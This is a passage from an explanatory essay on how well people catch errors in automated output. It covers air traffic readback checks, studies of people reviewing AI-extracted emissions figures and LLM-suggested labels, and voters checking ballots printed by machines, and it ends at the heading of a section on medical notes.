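In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021) cite earlier studies in which controllers handling aircraft between airports caught 90% of readback errors. Tower controllers caught 63%, and approach controllers, who do the job simulated in the Vienna trial, caught 50%. Helmke and colleagues suggest that controllers miss more errors when they have more transmissions to handle in a given time. Pilots answered an instruction meant for another aircraft in between 0.2% and 0.8% of cases, and in one study the people involved noticed only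 39% of these mix-ups.

These figures should not be applied to radar labels, because noticing that a pilot has said a wrong number is a different task from noticing one on a screen. But they show that trained professionals can miss half of the errors in a check they do routinely.

Helmke and colleagues wanted software to help with this listening. The software converts both transmissions into commands, as it does for the radar label, and compares their callsigns, types and values. Comparing the transmissions word by word does not work, because a pilot can repeat an instruction correctly in different words. For example, "nineteen eight" and "one one nine decimal eight" are the same radio frequency, and the pilot in the Air Serbia example might drop part of the callsign and say "going down" instead of "descend".

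In one example, a pilot asks to climb to flight level 380. The controller clears the aircraft to 370, but the pilot reads back 380. The proposed system would immediately show a yellow warning, remove it if the controller corrected the pilot, and turn it red if several seconds passed without a correction. It would not show a warning if a pilot left out the words "flight level", since pilots often do.

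False alarms are the main difficulty because readback errors are rare. If 2% of readbacks contain an error, a figure that Helmke and colleagues take from earlier work, then 20 in every 1,000 are wrong. The project aimed to detect at least half of the errors, with at least 90% of alarms correct. A system that found ten of the 20 errors could therefore raise only one false alarm among the 980 correct readbacks. An earlier system would have flagged about one readback in ten. Even if it had found all 20 errors, 80 of its 100 alarms would have been false, and controllers would probably have learned to ignore the alarms.

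In this design, a controller can acknowledge a warning or ignore it, and after a set time the system acknowledges it automatically, much as the Vienna system accepted the purple values.

The project later reported better detection than it had aimed for. According to *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the assistant detected over 80% of readback errors with a false alarm rate below 20%. The figures come from offline tests on transcripts of real radio traffic, and five Icelandic controllers also evaluated the assistant in a laboratory. CORDIS does not define the false alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 readbacks contain 20 errors and the system finds 16 of them. It would raise at most about four false alarms if the rate is the share of alarms that are false, as in the project's original target,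 but could raise as many as 196 if the rate is the share of correct readbacks that set off an alarm. CORDIS also described plans for trials with British controllers and a demonstration in Iceland's operational environment.

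## Emission figures that an AI extracted from company reports

Planting known errors lets researchers measure a catch rate directly, which was not possible in the Vienna trial. In *Bias in the Loop*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 after a 2025 preprint, Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that, as far as they knew, an AI had extracted from company reports. Participants had the source and the extracted figure on the same screen and no aircraft to direct in the meantime, so their situation was more like that of the paper supplier's clerk than that of the controllers.

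### One table on the screen

The participants lived in the United States and joined the study through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid online tasks. Each received £1.95. After three screens of instructions and two worked examples, they saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time, and checked one extracted figure against each.

The tables sort emissions into three "scopes" defined by the GHG Protocol, an accounting standard. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from a company's own operations, such as fuel burned in its vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity the company buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.

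One screen showed a table for Jelmoli, a Zurich department store. Above it was the question, "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The table had a column for 2019, a column for 2020, and rows for total emissions and for each scope. To answer, a participant would find the Scope 3 row, go across to the 2020 column and see 533, which matches. (The 2019 figure was 869.)

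The participant also had to apply rules that stayed at the bottom of the screen. The figure had to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount instead of a percentage, be in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and fit the definition of the scope. The participant then chose "Correct" or "Incorrect". The Jelmoli figure was in tonnes and, according to a footnote, included commuting, waste, paper and toner. "Correct" looks like the right answer, although a careful participant might wonder whether a table headed "Jelmoli" covers a whole company or one part of a larger group.

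Beck and colleagues wrote these suggestions by hand instead of having an AI produce them. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz design because a person behind the scenes plays the machine. The errors were based on ones that a language model had made in an earlier project, in which experts had also established the right answers. A wrong suggestion could come from the wrong year or scope, contain altered digits, or break one of the rules.

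Everyone saw the same three tables first, then the other seven in random order. Only those seven counted towards the scores. Four of their suggestions were wrong and three were right.

The researchers also varied three features of the task, which made eight groups:

- Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
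- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

### Which errors people caught

People caught some kinds of errors much more often than others. The rates below come from the preprint, and the examples show what each error could look like in the Jelmoli question.

| Kind of error | Example | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | 353 instead of 533 | about 82% |
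| Value from the wrong year or scope | 869, the figure for 2019 | about 77% |
| Value that breaks an extraction rule | a figure that leaves out some of the company's sites | 31% |

A participant who looks for a number with altered digits may not find it anywhere in the table, but a quick glance can seem to confirm a number from the wrong year because that number is in the table, as with the swapped addresses in the email. The difference between the two catch rates was statistically significant but only about five percentage points.

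Errors that broke a rule were much harder to catch. A value that breaks a rule can still match the source, like the date 5/6 in the email example, so an operator who doesn't apply the rule has no reason to suspect it. About seven in ten participants accepted the value, even though the rules were on the screen.

Participants made the opposite mistake with a table from BlackBerry, where only 21% accepted a correct suggestion. Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from the average emissions of the local electricity grid (the location-based method) or from the emissions of the electricity they have contracted to buy (the market-based method). Participants needed to understand this distinction to see that the suggestion was right. Beck and colleagues had chosen the task partly because it was not supposed to require specialist knowledge, and they acknowledge that a different report might have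 been more informative.

Participants scored 21% and 31% on the BlackBerry table and the rule-breaking one, where random guessing would have scored 50%. This suggests that most participants misunderstood these tables in the same way. If so, a second reviewer with the same training would probably not help much.

Over all seven scored tables, participants judged roughly 67% of suggestions correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who rejected everything without reading would have scored 57%. (Accepting everything would have scored 43%.)

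The published rates also allow a rough estimate of how often participants rejected correct suggestions. If each of the four kinds of error appeared once among the four wrong suggestions, participants caught about 67% of the errors on average. Given the overall score, they would then have rejected about a third of the correct suggestions. Most of those rejections came from the BlackBerry table, and the estimated rejection rate for the other two correct suggestions is around 10%.

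If reviewers caught 67% of errors, repaired every error they caught, and wrongly changed 10% of correct values, the residual-error formula implies they would improve the data only when the parser got more than about 13% of values wrong. This threshold is rough, because both rates would probably fall if the parser made fewer errors.

The experiment does not show how often people repair the errors they catch, because Beck and colleagues counted a wrong suggestion as correctly handled if the participant rejected it, whatever they typed in its place.

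### Checking with the first answer in view

Survey organisations have long had to check similar work. When someone describes their job in their own words, a coder turns the description into a code from a standard list, and a second person may verify the code. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the coder's choice and decides whether it is right. In the alternative, the verifier codes the answer without seeing that choice, which is a form of independent re-entry (covered in "Second checks in data entry and bank payments").

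In 2012, Lars Lyberg, Stephanie Eckman and two colleagues gave four reasons why dependent verification goes wrong. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the emissions experiment, summarises them. People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a code without checking it thoroughly. They use shortcuts, such as a first impression of how good the coder is. They may give more weight to how much they like or trust a source than to the evidence. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they may assume that an odd-looking code has a reason.

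Verifiers are more likely to accept a figure if they want to save effort or expect logic. A good first impression or a good feeling about the source could have the same effect, and a bad one could have the opposite effect.

The experiment tested three of these ideas. Requiring participants to type a value made rejecting a suggestion more work, the first three tables created a good or bad first impression, and a survey measured how people felt about AI. Beck and colleagues did not test the fourth idea because they could not observe whether participants assumed that the suggestions followed a pattern. They included the bonus as a possible remedy for careless checking in general.

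### Having to type the right value

Accepting a suggestion took one choice, but in the groups that had to type, rejecting one also meant finding and entering the right number. Participants in these groups rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, as the effort explanation predicts. Survey researchers know that some people similarly start answering "no" when every "yes" in a questionnaire leads to several more questions.

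Participants who had to type also made fewer false corrections, which complicates the effort explanation. Some may have rejected fewer figures to finish sooner. Others may have suspected an error, looked for the right number, found that it matched the one on the screen and changed their minds. For them, having to type would have been a useful check. The results don't show how common either response was.

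It is less clear whether typing affected accuracy overall. In the preprint's raw comparison, participants who had to type were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not differ in the preprint's regression, which adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

The raw result is arithmetically possible even though these participants missed more errors. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, a one-point rise in missed errors lowers accuracy by four-sevenths of a point, and a one-point fall in false corrections raises it by three-sevenths. A two-point gain therefore requires false corrections to have fallen by at least about five points.

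In the published abstract, Beck and colleagues report that the typing requirement led to fewer corrections and more missed errors, and they make no claim about its effect on accuracy. The best-supported conclusion is that typing changed which mistakes people made but had little or no effect on how many. Accuracy rose by two points, but that gain disappears after adjustment, so it is too weak a basis for recommending typing as a way to improve accuracy. But the abstract also leaves out the fall in false corrections, so a reader could easily conclude that typing only does harm.

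The paper supplier's choice depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejected order goes back for a second reading, a needless rejection wastes a few minutes, while a missed error could send 400 boxes to Leeds, so the supplier should make rejection as easy as possible. If what the clerk types goes straight to the warehouse, false corrections do more harm, and the typing requirement looks better.

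Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the ones that the first group flags. Accepting and rejecting would then be equally easy for the first group. They did not test this arrangement. It might bring back some of the false rejections, but the second group could notice when a flagged value was correct.

### First impressions, a bonus and time

The accuracy of the first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on how participants judged the other seven. Beck and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI, or they may have judged each table separately. Three tables may also have been too few to teach them much, since people learn that a system is unreliable only from the errors they notice. A clerk who has just seen several bad suggestions may not check the next ones more carefully.

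The bonus did not improve accuracy either. Participants offered it rejected slightly more suggestions, including correct ones, but the effect was too small to matter. The incentive was weak, because a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence on average, or about 4% of the basic payment. An employer therefore cannot infer much from this result about larger rewards. Participants may also have been trying hard already and found the difficult tables beyond them, since more effort would not have taught them the two methods for Scope 2.

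Response times did not indicate which answers were wrong. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or incorrectly, and almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on correct ones. They sped up from 71 seconds per table over the first three tables to 48 seconds over the rest.

The evidence is mixed on whether slower participants did better. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. But in the regression, which grouped participants into quarters by time, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct values. A supplier could use timing to spot a clerk who approves an order in two seconds, but it could not assume that a clerk who takes a minute has understood the order.

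### People who distrust AI

A week before the main task, 3,187 people answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Beck and colleagues invited all of them to the task, but only 1,230 took part, so they recruited another 1,554 participants who had not answered the questions.

Among people who answered the survey, the half with more negative views of AI were more accurate. They missed fewer errors than the other half, but also rejected more correct values. The link between attitudes and accuracy remained after adjustment for demographics and time. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those with more positive views of AI.

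Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. This is a correlation, since the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. Experience with spreadsheets or bad software, for example, could make people both more sceptical and better at checking tables.

Another reason for caution is that most of the scored suggestions were wrong, so a general readiness to reject was an advantage. A sceptic who read no more carefully than anyone else but rejected an extra five suggestions in every hundred, whether right or wrong, would be 0.7 percentage points more accurate in this experiment. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong, the same habit would lower accuracy by 4.9 points.

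In terms from the rare-target studies, the sceptics may have had a different criterion, better sensitivity, or both. Their extra false corrections suggest that at least their criterion differed. An employer who chose sceptical clerks to check a good parser's output might therefore get more needless rejections and little benefit.

Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of reviewers. They warn that AI researchers who check their own systems may overlook errors because they tend to view AI favourably. The precaution is reasonable, but the experiment did not study AI researchers.

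### Beyond paid volunteers and ten tables

The participants had done a median of 523 earlier tasks on Prolific, but they were not accountants. A specialist in emissions reporting would surely do better on the BlackBerry table, but might not catch more altered digits, because spotting those takes attention more than knowledge.

The planted errors, four in seven items, were also far more common than most organisations would tolerate. The low-prevalence studies suggest that participants would miss more of them if errors were rare, and the task was too short for fatigue to build up. The rates of 82% and 77% may therefore be too high for someone who checks figures all day from a parser that seldom fails.

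There were four kinds of error but only four wrong suggestions among the scored tables, so the rates for some kinds may come from a single table. The researchers also chose tables on which earlier non-experts had agreed to varying degrees, instead of drawing them at random from company reports. The ranking of the errors is therefore more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact percentages.

Because the AI was simulated, the researchers chose the mix of errors. They based the errors on real kinds of mistake, but a particular parser could make them in very different proportions. If four-fifths of its errors broke a rule and the rest were copying mistakes, the same reviewers would catch only about 40% of its errors. A better parser might well make a larger share of rule-breaking errors, since copying a number correctly is usually easier than deciding whether it is the right number to copy.

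The stakes were also low. Beck argues that reviewing labels generally takes less thought and has milder consequences than other algorithm-assisted decisions, and that reviewers know they can overrule the machine. People might check more carefully if they could harm someone or lose their job by making a mistake. The experiment's only evidence on this is that a very small bonus didn't help.

Even with these limits, the weak performance on rules is just as worrying for emissions data. Beck and colleagues point out that reviewers who miss such errors may unintentionally favour companies that report their emissions in unclear or misleading ways. Beck also describes a more encouraging earlier project, which found that having non-experts check a language model's extractions could greatly reduce the need for experts. The two findings are compatible if non-experts check the simple tables and pass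 the difficult ones to experts, but people who misunderstand a rule may not recognise which tables are difficult.

### Does the suggestion change the answer?

Beck and colleagues measured how often people missed errors, but they had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions. Their results therefore don't show how many misses were due to anchoring or automation bias from seeing the AI's value first. Someone who accepted a figure that broke a rule might have picked the same figure unaided through ordinary misunderstanding.

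*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include an unaided group, although its task had no single right answer. Paid online workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal". Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by one of two language models, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The published abstract reports 350 annotators and the preprint 410, but both report about 7,000 annotations.

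Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, the majority agreed with only 40% of GPT-4's labels. When people could see the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. All five people agreed most often when the suggested labels were already highlighted, on 38% of GPT-4's labels compared with 8% without suggestions.

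The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Majorities found people "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts when unaided, and in 19 when GPT-4's suggestions were listed beside the text.

The suggestions clearly influenced people's answers, but a changed answer is not necessarily an error in a task like this, and the suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would have overlooked. The effect would probably be smaller for a number printed in a table, where a careful reader has less room for judgement, and larger for an emissions figure whose rules the reader only half understands.

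The people who saw suggestions were also more confident in their answers and felt they understood the community better, but their scores on simple questions testing basic understanding did not differ significantly from the unaided group's.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save time either. Participants averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without any. But the assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful each set of suggestions had been, so Schroeder and colleagues cannot conclude that reviewing suggestions is slower than working alone.

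The same experiment shows that a parser can seem more accurate than it is when it is scored against labels that people chose after seeing its output. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unwarranted labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels that people chose unaided, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels that people chose after seeing its suggestions. The score rose because the suggestions had moved people's labels closer to GPT-4's output. A company that scores its parser against approved records could make the same mistake, because every error that an operator misses is then counted as a correct answer.

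## Voters checking ballots printed by a machine

Many of the mistakes in the emissions experiment came from rules that participants only partly understood. Voters know which candidates they chose, so they need no expertise to spot a wrong name on a printed ballot. But unless they brought a list, they have to check the ballot from memory.

### How a ballot-marking device works

A ballot-marking device is a computer with a touch screen and a printer. The voter picks candidates on the screen, looks over a summary of the choices, and presses a button to print a paper ballot. Some devices print every candidate's name with the chosen ones marked, and others print only the choices. The voter carries the ballot to a scanner, which counts it and drops it into a box. The paper is the official record of the vote, and the voter signs off on it by feeding it into the scanner.

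These devices help people with disabilities vote, offer several languages, and stop voters from choosing too many candidates in a contest. But because software controls the printing, a hacked device could show the right choices on the screen and print a different name.

Officials can check a scanner by counting the paper ballots by hand, but that count would repeat any errors in the printing. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) makes this objection to relying on risk-limiting audits, in which officials check the reported result against a sample of paper ballots. If voters have not checked their printouts, officials have no trustworthy record to audit.

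### A mock election with an error on every ballot

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They bought used voting machines on eBay and modified them to print ballots that didn't match voters' choices. Over three days in 2019, 241 people voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 election. Poll workers told them the study was about the usability of a new kind of voting machine.

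The software changed one randomly chosen contest on every printed ballot. In most groups, it could switch the vote to another candidate, delete it, or add a vote where the voter had left a blank. An observer noted which voters looked at their ballots for at least two seconds. The researchers also counted how many voters told a poll worker that something was wrong, and how many identified the altered contest in a survey afterwards.

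Three groups, 91 people in all, received no help. On average, 40% of them looked at the ballot, 6.6% (six people) told a poll worker about the error, and 7.8% (seven people) identified it in the survey. The other groups received a sign, a spoken reminder, or a reminder and a list of candidates to vote for.

| Help | People | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker | Identified the error in the survey |
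|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Reminder at check-in to review the ballot | 30 | 47% | 6.7% | 13% |
| Reminder at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% | 16% |
| Question at the scanner: had they carefully reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% | 19% |
| List, and the reminder about the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% | 38% |
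| List, and the question about reviewing each selection | 21 | 95% | 86% | 71% |

The sign was as ineffective as the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight experiment, and 11 of the 30 people in the group with the sign did not notice it. The reminder at check-in didn't help much either, perhaps because people had to fill in a whole ballot before they could act on it.

Reminders at the scanner were better timed. Of the 56 people who heard one and had no list, eight (14%) told a poll worker about the error, compared with six of the 91 people (7%) who had no help. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

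After hearing that the paper was the official record, 23 of 25 people looked at their ballots, but only four reported the error. Across the groups with usable timings, people who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing and submitting their ballots, while the others took 43 seconds.

The list made the biggest difference, but the rise in reports was statistically significant only when the poll worker also asked about each selection. Bernhard and colleagues emphasise that 73% (19 of 26) of the people who voted exactly as the list directed noticed the error. Another eight people had the list but voted differently, and only one of them noticed. The 73% excludes these eight, who ignored one instruction and may have been less careful about others. Among all 34 people with a list, 20 (59%) identified the error in the survey.

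The lists also mixed candidates from different parties at random. People following one may have checked their ballots to make sure they had done the task properly, rather than because they wanted a preferred candidate to win. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that voters bring lists of their own choices, but they did not test such lists.

The 91 people without help noticed errors more often in the first five contests, such as governor or US senator. Five of the 37 people with an error there identified it, compared with two of the other 54. Voting for a single party may also have helped, because those voters could check each candidate's party instead of remembering every name. Nine of them noticed a switch to another party's candidate, and six of the nine wrote that they noticed because of the party.

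### Looking at the ballot and finding the error

A voter can miss an error because they never look at the ballot or because they look and don't notice the error. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) measured these two failures separately. In Houston, 108 people voted from a list that they all kept throughout. The ballots had either five or 40 contests, and the researchers altered either one contest or 40% of them.

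Only 25 people looked at the printout, but 19 of them (76%) found at least one change. Kortum and colleagues conclude that voters can usually find errors, but most don't try. Reminders made people much more likely to look. Of those who received written reminders on the screen and spoken ones before and after voting, 44% looked at the printout, compared with 2% of those who received none.

In Ann Arbor, 36 of the 91 people without help looked at their ballots, and only seven identified the error. The 76% from Houston does not show that any voter who looks will probably find an error, because the task there was easier in several ways. Everyone had a list, some ballots contained many changes, and finding one change was enough to count. Most of the people who looked had the short ballot, since voters were more than twice as likely to look when there were five contests instead of 40.

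### When finding changes is the task

Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, then required participants to check. Before voting, they told 64 people that their job was to find anywhere the printed ballot differed from how they had voted. After printing, each person circled or highlighted any errors they found, with the list in hand. The researchers also told them that there might be no errors.

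Participants made four mistakes in 1,440 contests, missing three changes and flagging one contest that was correct. The abstract gives the accuracy as 99.8%, but four mistakes in 1,440 is closer to 99.7%. That accuracy includes many contests with nothing wrong. If the experimental groups were equal in size, about 224 contests contained a change, and participants caught nearly 99% of the changes. They did so on both long and short ballots and with both printed layouts.

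The participants had no special training and worked at an ordinary speed, taking an average of 57 seconds to check five contests and 226 seconds to check 40. But they had a complete reference and compared two pieces of paper, which is closer to the paper supplier's clerk comparing a form with an email than to a voter trying to remember which judge they chose.

The experiments differ in whether people heard a reminder to check the printed ballot, had a list to compare it with, and knew that it might contain changes.

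| Experiment | Reminder or instruction at the time of checking | List | Told to look for changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor, no help | No | No | No | 6.6% told a poll worker |
| Ann Arbor, reminder or question at the scanner | Yes | No | No | 14% told a poll worker |
| Houston 2020, no reminders | No | Yes | No | At most 2% found a change |
| Houston 2020, reminders | Yes | Yes | No | About a third found a change |
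| Ann Arbor, list and reminder or question | Yes | Yes | No | 68% told a poll worker |
| Houston 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly 99% of changes caught |

The last figure is a share of changes and the others are shares of people, so they can't be compared precisely. But the pattern suggests that the list and the reminder depend on each other. A list did almost nothing for people in Houston who had no reason to compare it with their ballots, and reminding people in Ann Arbor to check did little when they had nothing to check against.

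Expecting changes probably also helps people catch errors, though the 2022 experiment does not isolate this effect because it also made checking compulsory. Many people in Ann Arbor seem not to have considered that the machine might change a vote. Of the 44 who wrote in the survey that their ballot was wrong, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves. An operator who blames themselves for an error may correct it without reporting the machine.

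For an employer, the 2022 result is good evidence that ordinary people can compare a short record with a written source almost perfectly when that is their only task. It is much weaker evidence of what the same people will do at the end of another task, when they believe they have already finished.

### How long real voters look

People may check less carefully in mock elections because nothing is at stake. Researchers can't plant errors in real ballots, but they can time how long real voters look at them. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, a blog post by the computer scientist Andrew Appel, summarises a 2018 study by Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks. They watched 87 voters in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in a primary election with 18 contests on the ballot, and 47% did not look at their printed ballot. The rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, less time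 than the Houston participants in 2022 spent on a single contest.

At another Tennessee election, DeMillo and colleagues stopped voters about 150 feet from the polling place, showed them an unmarked ballot and asked whether it was the one they had just used. When one contest listed entirely wrong candidates, 56% said yes. This is weak evidence for Appel's conclusion that voters are not capable of verifying their ballots, because it tested memory for a list of candidates some time after the vote, with no printout of the person's own choices. A commenter on the post adds that one of the contests was uncontested and another was at the bottom of the ballot, so many voters may have paid no attention to them. The observations in Gatlinburg are stronger evidence, although they show only whether people looked.

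Georgia commissioned a much larger observation study during the November 2020 election. Observers watched more than 4,000 voters in 39 precincts, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which obtained the results through a public records request. They found that 20% of voters did not check their ballots, 31% looked for less than a second, 30% for between one and five seconds, and 19% for more than five seconds.

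Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the study proved that voters review their ballots. DeMillo said an attacker could count on many voters casting their ballots without examining them. Both claims are consistent with the figures, since many voters looked at their ballots but few could have read the whole thing. A voter who looks for five seconds might check only the presidential contest, so voters could catch errors in that contest much more often than errors in a contest for county judge.

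These figures also suggest that the Ann Arbor voters behaved fairly normally. Without help, 40% of them looked at their printed ballots for at least two seconds, while 49% of Georgia's voters looked for at least one. In Houston, 2% of the people who weren't reminded to look did so, which seems far too low for a real election, as Kortum and colleagues expected.

Voters' own accounts are much more flattering. In *Confidence in Georgia 2020 21 Elections*, a report from the Center for Election Innovation & Research, 90% of surveyed voters said they had double-checked their printed ballot. Some may have counted a glance as a check, or meant that they had reviewed the summary on the screen. Either way, asking operators whether they check is much less reliable than watching them.

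### Checking the wrong version

Later usability research helps explain why people skip the printout. In *How voters review and verify ballots*, a Center for Civic Design study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Suzanne Chapman, Lynn Baumeister and Whitney Quesenbery watched 35 people vote twice, first by hand on paper and then on one of three ballot-marking devices.

Fewer than half of the participants realised that officials would count the printout as their vote. Some took it for a receipt, and others thought the machine had already recorded their choices. Most trusted the printer to reproduce what was on the screen, as a printer at home would. The devices' instructions emphasised reviewing the screen before printing, which made that review seem like the last step. Participants spent an average of 59 seconds reviewing the screen and 32 seconds checking and casting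 the paper.

So these voters did check their choices, but mainly on the screen, where a hacked device would show them correctly. One person in Ann Arbor told a poll worker, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." The paper supplier would have the same problem if its clerk approved a form on the screen and the warehouse then acted on a separate file generated from it. Even a careful reading of the form would not catch an error introduced after approval.

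In Georgia in 2020, machine-printed ballots recorded votes as both text and a barcode. Voters could check the text, but the scanners read the barcode, which voters could not check. Officials later counted the presidential votes by hand from the text. This could expose barcodes that did not match the text, but not text that differed from what the voter had chosen.

Reviewing choices on the screen still helps when the device records votes faithfully, because people also make their own mistakes. In the Center for Civic Design's study, 16 participants made errors on the device and 11 of them fixed the errors, leaving five with uncorrected errors. When marking paper by hand, 11 made errors and only one fixed them, leaving ten. However, the sample was small, and everyone used the device second, after practising on the same ballot. Security experts who recommend hand-marked ballots have a different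 concern, that one piece of malicious software could change many votes in the same direction.

Making the printed ballot easier to read may help voters who look at it, though neither the Ann Arbor nor the Houston experiments found a reliable effect of layout. The Center for Civic Design's *Ensuring that voters verify their ballot needs a holistic approach* recommends text of at least 10 points, preferably 11, and reminders throughout the polling place. *Legibility of Summary-Style Printed Ballots* (Baumeister, Quesenbery and Laskowski, 2025) examines what makes a printed list of choices easy to verify, including whether blind voters can have software read it aloud.

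Getting more voters to check their ballots may require changes to the polling place as well as the printed ballot. Both the Ann Arbor and the Houston researchers suggest a separate area between the printer and the scanner where voters can check their ballots without holding up the queue. In Ann Arbor, the groups given spoken reminders took a median of 72 seconds to submit a printed ballot, compared with 33 seconds in the groups without them. *Check it to Protect it* (2025) uses mock elections with 60 Rice University undergraduates to study what leads voters to verify their ballots.

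### Why few complaints do not prove few errors

Election officials know how many voters have complained about misprints, but not how many ballots a device has misprinted. The number of complaints depends on both the number of errors and the catch rate. Bernhard and colleagues show how misleading the complaint count can be with a calculation about an attacker trying to reverse an election result.

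Suppose that each polling place has 1,000 voters and the leading candidate is ahead by 1%, or ten votes. Switching one ballot from the leader to the rival narrows the gap by two votes, so voters must miss five switched ballots per polling place for the attacker to force a tie.

If voters catch and correct a share *d* of misprinted ballots, the attacker has to misprint 5 ÷ (1 − *d*) ballots for five to survive. The number of complaints is *d* times that:

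complaints per polling place = 5*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If voters correct 20% of the misprinted ballots, the attacker has to misprint 6.25 ballots on average, and 1.25 voters complain. If they correct 80%, the attacker has to misprint 25 ballots, and 20 voters complain.

| Misprints that voters correct | Ballots misprinted | Complaints | Wrong ballots counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 5.4 | 0.35 | 5 |
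| 20% | 6.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 5 |

The same number of wrong ballots is counted in every row, so the attack has the same effect on the result. But officials would receive about one complaint for every three polling places in the first row and about 20 per polling place in the last. Complaints rise faster than the correction rate because each corrected ballot adds a complaint and also forces the attacker to misprint another ballot.

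An official who receives one complaint cannot estimate how many misprints there were without knowing the catch rate. If voters catch 80% of misprints, one complaint suggests just over one misprint. If they catch 6.6%, it suggests about 15, of which 14 went unnoticed. (Bernhard and colleagues put the ratio of undetected errors to reported ones at almost twenty to one, but their own results give about 14 to one.) For the same reason, the paper supplier should be careful about concluding from a week with few complaints that its parser made few mistakes.

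A few voters would complain even if every device worked perfectly, because they misremember their choices or press the wrong name. Officials have no practical way to prove which complaints are genuine. If they respond drastically to a handful, people could disrupt an election by inventing problems, but if they wait for many, an attack could succeed first. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that, in an election with a 0.5% margin, voters would have to catch more than 80% of misprints before 1% of all voters complained, a level that might justify rerunning the election. They would have to catch about 29% before 0.1% complained, a level that might justify an investigation.

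These thresholds assume that everyone votes on a device. In Maryland, where most people mark paper by hand, only 1.8% of voters used one. An attacker there would have to alter a large share of those ballots to change the same result, so a catch rate of only 6.7% would be enough for 1% of device users to complain.

The model can overstate the chance of detection, because it assumes that the attacker picks ballots at random. Hacked software could instead target people who leave contests blank or use large text, if they are less likely to catch a change. Appel points out that a hacked device could also avoid cheating twice within ten minutes, so that a voter who complained and tried again would get a correct ballot.

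A lack of complaints can still be informative when the election is large enough. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported no incorrectly printed ballots in Georgia's 2020 elections. Joe Biden won the state by just under 12,000 votes, so an attacker who created that lead by switching votes would have needed to get about 6,000 misprints past voters. Even at the 6.6% catch rate from Ann Arbor, that would have produced more than 400 complaints. The lack of complaints is therefore meaningful evidence against such an attack, provided that poll workers recorded complaints and someone compared them across the state, which is why Bernhard and colleagues recommend central tracking.

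Kortum and colleagues are more hopeful about small numbers of complaints. In their 2020 paper, they cite the computer scientist Dan Wallach's argument that officials can isolate and examine a machine after just one voter catches one change. Removing a suspect machine is also a small step compared with rerunning an election. This approach works if officials believe the voter and if an examination can find the fault, but Bernhard and colleagues warn that a sophisticated attack might leave no digital trace.

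Kortum and colleagues also recommend that election staff cast test votes from a script while the polls are open. Because the script records what the tester meant to choose, a mismatch on paper is much harder to dismiss as a memory lapse. Malicious software might detect testers by their voting speed and misprint only other people's ballots, so staff would have to imitate the pace and choices of real voters. Bernhard and colleagues cite earlier work which found that testing cannot reliably rule out misprinting, and they still want voters to check the paper.

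## Medical notes and prescription directions signed by clinicians

A doctor signing a medical note is much like a voter holding a printed ballot. The doctor knows what they dictated or what happened in the consultation, but usually has to check the note against memory. Unlike voters, doctors do this many times a day, and other clinicians act on what they sign.

### What the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% counts

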